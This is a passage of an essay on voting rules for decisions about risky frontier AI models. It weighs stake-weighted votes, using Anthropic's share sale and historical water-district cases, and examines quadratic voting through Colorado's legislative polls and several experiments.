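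Anthropic's sale also weakens Rehnquist's argument that people won't put their property at risk without a dominant voice. Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion, even though the public buyers can't outvote the founders, and the shares bought by seven technology companies carry no general vote. Those companies may care less about votes because several of them also sell to Anthropic and have contractual rights. Still, investors will evidently supply large sums without control, so a society that gave them no extra say over extinction risk wouldn't necessarily lose their investment.

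### Are investments like expensive tastes?

If votes are proportional to stakes, people who can choose their stakes can give themselves more votes. Goodin and Tanasoca compare having more interests to having expensive tastes. Suppose someone has learned to enjoy only champagne, while a friend is just as happy with beer. Most people would not think the champagne drinker deserves a larger income in order to be as satisfied as the friend. Similarly, a person who has invested in twenty industries may not deserve a larger total say than someone who has invested in none.

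Angell and Huseby reply that a say in a decision isn't scarce the way champagne is. If you get a vote on a decision that doesn't affect me, I lose nothing. This is a good reply when your extra interests concern decisions that I have no stake in. For example, a person who buys a cottage can vote on the village's drains without taking anything from people elsewhere.

The reply doesn't work for a decision that affects everyone, because each person's share of the votes then depends on everyone else's stakes, and extra votes for investors reduce other people's share. In the example of a hundred people voting on a stronger AI model, a bystander has 0.5% of the votes if votes are divided by net stake and the risk is 1%. If the ten investors each had 40 to gain instead of 20, the bystander's share would fall to about 0.33%, though the bystander would face the same danger and the same small loss.

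### Investing to gain votes

The Tulare rule let anyone with enough money buy votes by buying land. Rehnquist worried that if tenants could vote, a large landowner might gain votes more cheaply by creating short leases for loyal employees. He used this as a reason to exclude all tenants, including those whose livelihoods depended on the land. Tenants with long leases could bargain with their landlords for the right to vote, but the landlords could refuse.

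Buying existing shares doesn't always distort a vote weighted by stakes, since the seller's stake falls as the buyer's rises. But the buyer's voting power depends only on the size of the stake, so the buyer could vote against the investment. Suppose one bystander bought the investors' entire gain of 200 for a price that didn't depend on the result. At a 1% risk, this person would have a net stake of about 196 in favor of building and could still vote against it. Building would then lose by about 323 to 89, although total expected gains would still exceed total expected losses. Few opponents of AI would sacrifice that much money, but someone who had secretly hedged the investment would lose little by voting this way.

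A company can also increase the amount at stake by spending more. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has commercial reasons to reserve capacity early, and nothing suggests that it signed these contracts to gain influence. But if votes followed stakes, each contract that made a halt more expensive would also give more votes to the people who opposed one. Officials could count only the stakes people had on an earlier date, as companies do when they decide which shareholders may vote. This would stop last-minute purchases but reward anyone who invested before the public noticed the danger.

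### Stakes made by endangering others

Some chosen stakes exist only because the person who chose them puts other people at risk. Suppose a developer builds a dam that endangers the village below, then claims extra votes on whether to drain the reservoir because draining it would cost the developer a fortune. Even though the loss would be real, it seems perverse to give the developer more power over the villagers' safety because the developer endangered them.

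Angell and Huseby exclude interests in harming others, but this doesn't clearly cover the developer, who would be happier if the dam were safe, or an AI investor, who doesn't want anyone to die. To cover them, we would have to extend the exclusion to gains that depend on imposing a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it. The risk has to be serious because even driving to work imposes some risk on strangers.

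If the investors' gains counted for nothing among the hundred voters, but each investor kept a weight of 1 for the danger they share with everybody else, then at a 1% risk building would fail by 119 to 99 instead of passing by 277 to 119. This is the wrong result by the standard of total gains and losses, so anyone who excludes the investors' gains must think people shouldn't gain power from a danger they created, even when using that power would do more good than harm.

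The professionals in the example would also gain from the dangerous model, but they didn't fund it. It would be harsh to ignore their better medical treatment or easier work just because someone else took a risk to provide it. An investor who helped create the danger, particularly after a prospectus warned about it, has a weaker case for extra votes.

### Stakes made by relying on the rules

People also plan their lives around laws that might change. A farmer may have bought land in Tulare because the district promised to deliver water, and a retired teacher may own AI shares through a pension fund. Neither did anything wrong by trusting the rules in force at the time.

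This gives them a claim to fair treatment, such as advance notice of a change or compensation for a sudden loss. It is harder to see why this would give them more power over whether the rule should change, because a bad rule would then become harder to repeal the more people profited from it. The founders of the Salt River district did get their preferred voting rule before they took part. Many members of the landowners' association objected to a 1922 law that would have given each landowner an equal vote, and in 1936 the legislature agreed to allocate votes by acreage. Even so, the legislature later changed the voting rules without needing the landowners' consent.

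Buyers of Anthropic's shares relied on rules that gave them very little say. They can reasonably ask the company to honor those rules, but they can't also claim that their investment entitles them to a larger vote on risks to everyone.

### Stakes people could hardly refuse

Many people will come to depend on AI without really choosing to. A translator whose clients stop paying for unassisted work may have to retrain as an editor of AI translations. A country with too few doctors may build its clinics around AI screening and later be unable to run them without it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that people pushed into an arrangement by poverty, such as those who accept bad jobs, have joined it freely. The same reasoning applies to the translator and the country.

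These stakes should count in full. Ellison also chose, in a sense, to live below the levees, and nobody would take that as a reason to ignore the danger to his home. The translator and the country stand to lose things basic to how they live, and they had few ways to avoid depending on AI.

Counting them fully could still help the companies that created the dependence. A company could offer cheap AI to a million small businesses and later cite their needs as a reason to let it build something more dangerous. To prevent this, officials would have to consider what the businesses stand to lose in each decision. The businesses would lose a great deal if the existing service disappeared but usually much less if nobody built a stronger model, so they would get a large say over the existing service and a smaller one over the new model.

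People won't fit neatly into these categories. An engineer at an AI company may help create the risk, have built a career relying on current law, and need the salary to stay in the country. Sorting millions of voters by how freely they chose their stakes would be even harder than measuring the stakes, and voters would have more reason to lie.

### Whose money is at risk?

Investors can reply that it is easy to vote for caution when other people's money is at risk. If the public halts a model, shareholders may lose savings they invested in good faith, while other voters see no direct financial loss. A rule that ignored these losses would let a majority destroy a great deal of value without noticing. This was also Rehnquist's most reasonable point, since Boswell did have to pay for a third of the canal.

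The reply is a good argument for giving investors some say over decisions that mainly affect profits, but it is less convincing when other people's lives are at risk. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. If an accident costs more than the company can pay, the victims bear the rest. Shareholders therefore have a reason to accept some risks whose expected harm to society outweighs the benefits. Patients who own no shares might also lose years of life if a halt delayed a treatment they were waiting for.

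Money is also easier to protect without votes. A government that stopped a model could compensate investors, at least for what they had spent before anyone proposed the limit. Full compensation could be very expensive. Anthropic's stock was worth roughly $1.5 trillion in total at its closing price on November 20, 2026, though much of that value would remain after a halt to stronger models. A government might reasonably refuse to pay for profits that depended on running an unacceptable risk. But even partial compensation would be impossible if humans went extinct.

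## Quadratic voting: the Colorado legislature

If officials weighted votes by stakes, they would have to measure the stakes, and voters would have a reason to lie to them. Quadratic voting avoids much of this problem by making voters give something up for extra votes, which shows how much an issue matters to them. One of its first political tests was on a budget problem in Colorado.

### Forty-one legislators and 107 bills

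In spring 2019, more than 100 bills in Colorado's legislature needed over $120 million in total, but budget writers had set aside only $40 million, according to The Colorado Sun. Democrats controlled both chambers and had to choose which bills to fund. The year before, each House Democrat had cast one vote for each of 15 bills, which left what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with about the same support. A friend put Hansen in touch with Glen Weyl, an economist who had helped invent quadratic voting.

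Under this rule, casting *v* votes on an issue costs *v*² credits. The first vote on a bill costs one credit, but two votes cost four and three cost nine. A legislator with 100 credits could spend them in any of these ways, or mix them:

| Bills supported | Votes on each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 House Democrats each had 100 credits to spend on 107 bills. Nobody put all 100 on one bill, and many spread their votes thinly. Senate Bill 85, on equal pay for women, came first by a wide margin.

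The ranking was only advisory, and party leaders funded some bills that ranked low, such as an overhaul of sales tax collection. A proposal to legalize sports betting also got few votes, and Hansen thought members had saved their credits because they expected it to be funded anyway. The Democrats funded more than 40 bills in the end, but Hansen said they would have funded many of them under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favorite bills instead of using quadratic voting. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who led the effort there, thought this was more straightforward and gave much the same results.

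RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, by the nonprofit that helped run the polls, records that state agencies tried quadratic voting in 2020, Democrats in both chambers used it in 2021, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reports that in 2023 each Democrat had 99 credits, one short of the 100 needed to cast ten votes on a single bill, and that together they ranked 140 bills. The ballots were anonymous. Kerry Donovan, a former state senator, complained that lobbyists could manipulate the poll out of public view, and blamed the poll for the failure of a bill on wildfire investigations.

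A conservative group and a resident sued. In Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024), Judge David Goldberg held that the secret polls broke the state's open meetings law, because voters couldn't see how their representatives had ranked the bills. He called quadratic voting itself useful and lawful, as long as legislators did it openly.

In April 2024 the Democrats asked members to pick their top bills in three categories and published each member's choices (KUNC, *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities*, 2024). Goodland confirms in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that this replaced the quadratic system. The ruling had required the Democrats to drop only the secrecy, so they may not have valued the quadratic rule very much.

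### Why the price is squared

Suppose a voter has *s* at stake in an issue and thinks each extra vote has a chance *q* of deciding it. An extra vote is then worth *qs* to that voter. Someone who has already bought *v* votes pays about 2*v* for a little more influence, since that is how fast *v*² rises. The voter therefore keeps buying until

2*v* = *qs*, or *v* = *qs*/2

If *q* is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to their stake, and nobody has to measure it.

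Suppose that in the Cambridge housing vote, each of the ten renters would gain $10,000 from the taller buildings, each of the 90 homeowners would lose $100, and each extra vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result. An extra vote is then worth $10 to a renter, who buys five votes for $25, and ten cents to a homeowner, who buys a twentieth of a vote for a quarter of a cent if the rules allow fractions. In total, the renters have 50 votes and the homeowners have 4.5. This gives the renters about 92% of the votes, the same share as when officials weighted the votes by stakes.

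Other pricing rules don't have this effect. If every vote cost $1, the homeowners would buy none, since a vote is worth only ten cents to them, and each renter would keep buying as long as a vote was worth more than $1. The people who cared most, or could spend most, would decide everything. If *v* votes cost *v*³, a person with four times the stake would buy only twice as many votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that squaring is the only pricing rule that leads to the best total result, provided voters agree on the chance that an extra vote decides the outcome.

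Colorado's legislators probably didn't meet that condition. If Hansen was right about the sports betting bill, members who thought it was safe saw almost no chance that their votes would matter, so the bill ranked well below its importance to them. The leaders could correct this because the poll was only advisory. But in a binding vote on a limit to extinction risk, if most voters assumed the limit was certain to pass, they would spend their votes on other things, and a small group of opponents could defeat it.

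### Votes for money

In the original version of quadratic voting, people buy votes with real money, and the system divides each person's payment among the other voters. Wealth therefore affects how many votes people buy. If a dollar matters half as much to a richer person as to a poorer one, the richer person will buy twice as many votes for the same stake.

This could easily change the result of the hundred-person vote on building a stronger AI model. At a 3% risk of extinction, the model lost by 238 to 190 when people's votes were proportional to their net stakes. If a dollar mattered half as much to each of the ten investors as to everyone else, the investors would buy twice as many votes, and the model would pass by about 354 to 238, even though total expected losses would still exceed total expected gains.

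The squared price restrains the rich somewhat, since casting a hundred times as many votes costs ten thousand times as much, and the other voters receive the money. But *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that in very unequal societies, one person, one vote may do better than quadratic voting with real money. The world as a whole is very unequal. A farmer in Malawi and a shareholder in San Francisco who feared extinction equally could buy very different numbers of votes against it, and few people would accept that as a fair way to decide whether both should face the risk.

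### Votes for equal credits

Colorado's legislators voted with credits that had no other use, and each legislator got the same number. This removes the influence of wealth but changes what the votes measure.

Suppose a voter has 3 at stake in a road and 4 in a school, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to decide either issue. The best way to spend 100 credits is to cast 6 votes on the road and 8 on the school, which costs 36 + 64 = 100. Another voter with 30 at stake in the road and 40 in the school also does best with 6 votes on the road and 8 on the school, though both issues matter ten times as much to them.

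Equal credits therefore show which issues matter most to each person, but not whether one person has more at stake than another. If votes were bought with money, a voter with ten times the stakes could show it by giving up more of everything else money buys, but a voter with credits can only give up votes on other issues.

The same is true of extinction. Two people who put all their credits on it get 10 votes each, even if one would lose 60 years of life and the other 10. People who think everyone should have an equal say over extinction may like this result, but it depends on both voters ignoring the rest of the ballot.

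In an earlier example, a farmer and a banker each had 10 at stake in a dangerous experiment, but the farmer had 10 at stake in everything else and the banker had 90. Dividing a single vote gave the farmer five times as much say over the experiment. With 100 credits each and one other issue on the ballot, the farmer would cast 7.1 votes on the experiment and the banker 1.1, a ratio of more than six to one. If the banker's other interests were split into nine issues with 10 at stake in each, the banker would cast 3.2 votes on the experiment and the ratio would fall to about 2.2 to one. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore change people's say over extinction by merging or splitting unrelated questions.

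If the ballot contains only one question, everyone spends all 100 credits on it and gets 10 votes, so the result is the same as under one person, one vote. A single worldwide vote on a frontier model would therefore come out the same under quadratic voting with equal credits as under ordinary majority rule.

### Storable votes and the rest of the ballot

Storable votes, an earlier idea from the economist Alessandra Casella, let people save votes from one decision and use them on a later one they care about more. Concentrating votes carries no penalty, so a person who saves five can cast all five at once. In a large electorate, the best version gives each voter one ordinary vote on each issue plus one bonus vote to use on any issue.

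Flanigan and colleagues propose a related method, which they call a multi-issue mechanism, for elections with more than two options. Several elections appear on one ballot. In each, a voter ranks the options and chooses a weight for that ranking, and the squares of a voter's weights can't add up to more than 1. The option whose first-choice votes have the highest total weight wins.

They assume that voters rank honestly, know nothing about how others will vote, and think that doubling their weight doubles their chance of deciding an election. Voters who want the best results for themselves will then weight each election by how much better their favorite is than the average of the other options. This difference is a reasonable measure of a voter's stake, and voters reveal it through the weights they choose, without being asked to report it.

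Quadratic voting gives everyone the same budget, so it undercounts people who have a lot at stake across the whole ballot. Flanigan and colleagues prove that in an election with *m* options, the best option can be at most δ*m*² times as good as the winner, where δ is the ratio of the largest total stakes of any voter to the smallest. A voter's total here is the square root of the sum of their squared stakes. With three options and equal totals, the limit is a factor of 9. If the largest total is ten times the smallest, the limit is 90.

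They suggest choosing issues that balance people's total stakes. A city voting on its bus service could put pothole repair on the same ballot, because people without cars depend on the buses and drivers care about the roads. But drivers who live beside a planned bus stop have a lot at stake in both issues, and adding a third issue to correct for this might make the first two groups' stakes unequal.

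A ballot on AI would have the same difficulty. At a 1% risk, each investor among the hundred voters had a net stake of 18.8 in the stronger model and each bystander had 1.99. For votes to be proportional to these stakes, the ballot would need another issue in which each bystander had about 18.7 at stake and the investors had nothing. An investor would then cast all 10 votes on the model and a bystander about 1.1. But to find such an issue, officials would need to know roughly how much everyone had at stake, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

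### What the experiments measured

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of the experiments, which compared quadratic voting with ordinary survey questions. In February 2016, 1,095 registered American voters rated ten proposals, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on most abortions, on a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Another 1,048 each spent 100 credits on votes for or against the same proposals, and 1,055 did both.

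People who used credits gave fewer extreme answers than people who used the ordinary scale. They took 132 seconds instead of 102, and revised their answers five times on average instead of once. About 65% of them finished the survey, nearly as many as in the ordinary version, so the unfamiliar method doesn't seem to have put many people off.

The extra revisions are good evidence that people weighed the proposals against each other. The fall in extreme answers is weaker evidence, because the budget makes it almost inevitable. Anyone can be "very strongly in favor" of all ten proposals on an ordinary scale, but 100 credits allow only three votes on each. The survey also didn't decide anything, so it couldn't show how people would vote when the result had consequences.

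In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested how the rules would affect election results. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians and asked about four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual teaching, immigration checks by police, teachers' tenure and votes on public borrowing. Each person voted on all four and divided 100 points among them by importance. Half then received one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified quadratic rule, which let them cast four votes counting 1 each, three counting 1.2 each, two counting 1.5 each, or one counting 2.

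Both rules gave the same results as simple majority voting on all four propositions, though the proposition on immigration checks failed by only 124.6 to 124.4 under the quadratic rule. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from the answers of each group. A minority won at least one proposition in 30% of the quadratic samples and 35% of the bonus-vote samples, averaged over several assumptions about how people vote.

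They scored the results by the points on the winning side, on a scale where coin flips would average 0% and always choosing the side with more points would earn 100%. When they combined the two groups and simulated people's votes, the quadratic rule scored 97%, bonus votes 94% and majority voting 89%. These differences were not statistically significant.

With the votes people actually cast, the quadratic rule lowered the total in 36% of the samples where a minority won something. One reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. About 40% chose the single heavy vote, but only 24% should have, given their own points.

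The scores also don't show whether quadratic voting gives more power to people with more at stake. Everyone had 100 points, so someone whose family faced deportation had no more total influence than someone who barely cared about any of the propositions. Casella and Sanchez needed some common scale, and giving everyone the same number of points makes it harder to exaggerate, but it assumes that everyone's total stakes are equal. The experiment therefore tested whether voters could sort their own priorities, which is all that equal points can be expected to achieve.

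A more recent trial in Brisbane, Australia, tested whether politicians respond to the extra information. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias surveyed residents on ten local issues, using credits in some suburbs and ordinary scales in others, and sent the results to about 25 city councilors. The councilors' votes tended to follow residents' opinions, but about equally closely with either kind of survey. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Councilors may also have distrusted the surveys or voted with their parties.

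### Cheaper votes through cooperation

Because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, friends can get more votes from their credits by supporting each other's issues. Suppose you care only about a road and I care only about a school. Acting alone, we each spend 100 credits to cast 10 votes on our own issue. If we agree to help each other, we can each spend 98 credits to cast 7 votes for the road and 7 for the school, which gives each project 14 votes.

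The advantage grows with the size of the group. A hundred people with a hundred different causes could each cast one vote for every cause, and each cause would get 100 votes instead of 10. Everyone outside the group would lose influence, even though the decisions would affect them as much as before. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying disadvantage of quadratic voting, with or without a budget. They note that earlier work assumed colluders want the best result for their group as a whole, and they study a stricter case in which people join only if they pay no more than before.

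A secret ballot makes these agreements harder to enforce, because I can promise to vote for your road and then spend everything on my school. This counts against the Colorado ruling. Hansen valued secrecy because it let members show what they wanted without pressure from colleagues. Publishing every member's votes would let the public hold them to account, but it would also let party leaders and lobbyists check who had kept a bargain. For a legislature, accountability probably matters more than that risk. Ordinary citizens don't answer to anyone for their votes, so a vote by the public on AI should be secret.

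False identities have a similar effect. If votes cost money, one person pays $100 for 10 votes, but someone who registers under ten names can get the same 10 votes for $10 by buying one under each name. Some cryptocurrency projects give people votes according to the square root of the coins they hold. A person with 100 coins has 10 votes, or 100 votes after moving the coins into 100 accounts. Kovalchuk and colleagues confirm that versions in which voters split their coins among proposals are vulnerable to this.

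Equal credits limit the problem of fake identities, since a second identity brings a second set of credits and so doubles a person's power, as it would under one person, one vote. Preventing this was easy in Colorado, where the organizers only had to send links to a few dozen legislators. A worldwide vote would need a reliable register of billions of adults, many of them in countries whose governments might want to add a few million fake names.

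### Paying for a mistaken fear

Quadratic voting records how much people think they have at stake. If they are wrong about a decision's effects, they will buy the wrong number of votes.

When officials weighted ballots by each voter's own estimate of extinction risk, anyone could gain votes by pretending to be certain of extinction. Quadratic voting discourages this. If votes cost money, a professional who believed the risk was 0.1% but bought as many votes as someone certain of extinction would pay more than 600 times as much as one who held the same belief and voted honestly. If voters use credits instead, those who exaggerate have less influence on everything else.

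Neither version corrects a sincere mistake about the risk, but credits limit the mistake's effect on the vote. Suppose several professionals vote with credits, and each has 10 at stake in one other issue. One who thinks the risk from the model is 0.1% casts 3.6 votes for building it, and one who thinks the risk is 20% casts 8.6 against. Even someone certain of extinction would cast just under 10. With money, that person would buy about 26 times as many votes as the one who thinks the risk is 0.1%.

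Campaigns would also change. In an ordinary vote, frightening someone who already opposes a model might only make them more likely to vote. Under quadratic voting with credits, convincing an opponent that the risk is 20% instead of 10% would raise their votes against the model from 5.4 to 8.6. Companies could likewise gain votes by persuading existing supporters to expect miraculous cures. Both sides would therefore have a reason to make their own supporters more extreme, even though advocates of quadratic voting hope it will discourage fanaticism.

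As of late 2026, there is no well-known case of an AI company, regulator or international body using quadratic voting to make a decision about frontier AI. Judging by the Colorado polls, it might be useful to, for example, a panel of safety researchers choosing which of a hundred possible tests to run with money for only forty. The panel's members would be easy to identify, they would have many choices to trade off, and someone could overrule an obvious mistake, none of which is true of a decision to build a model that might kill everyone.
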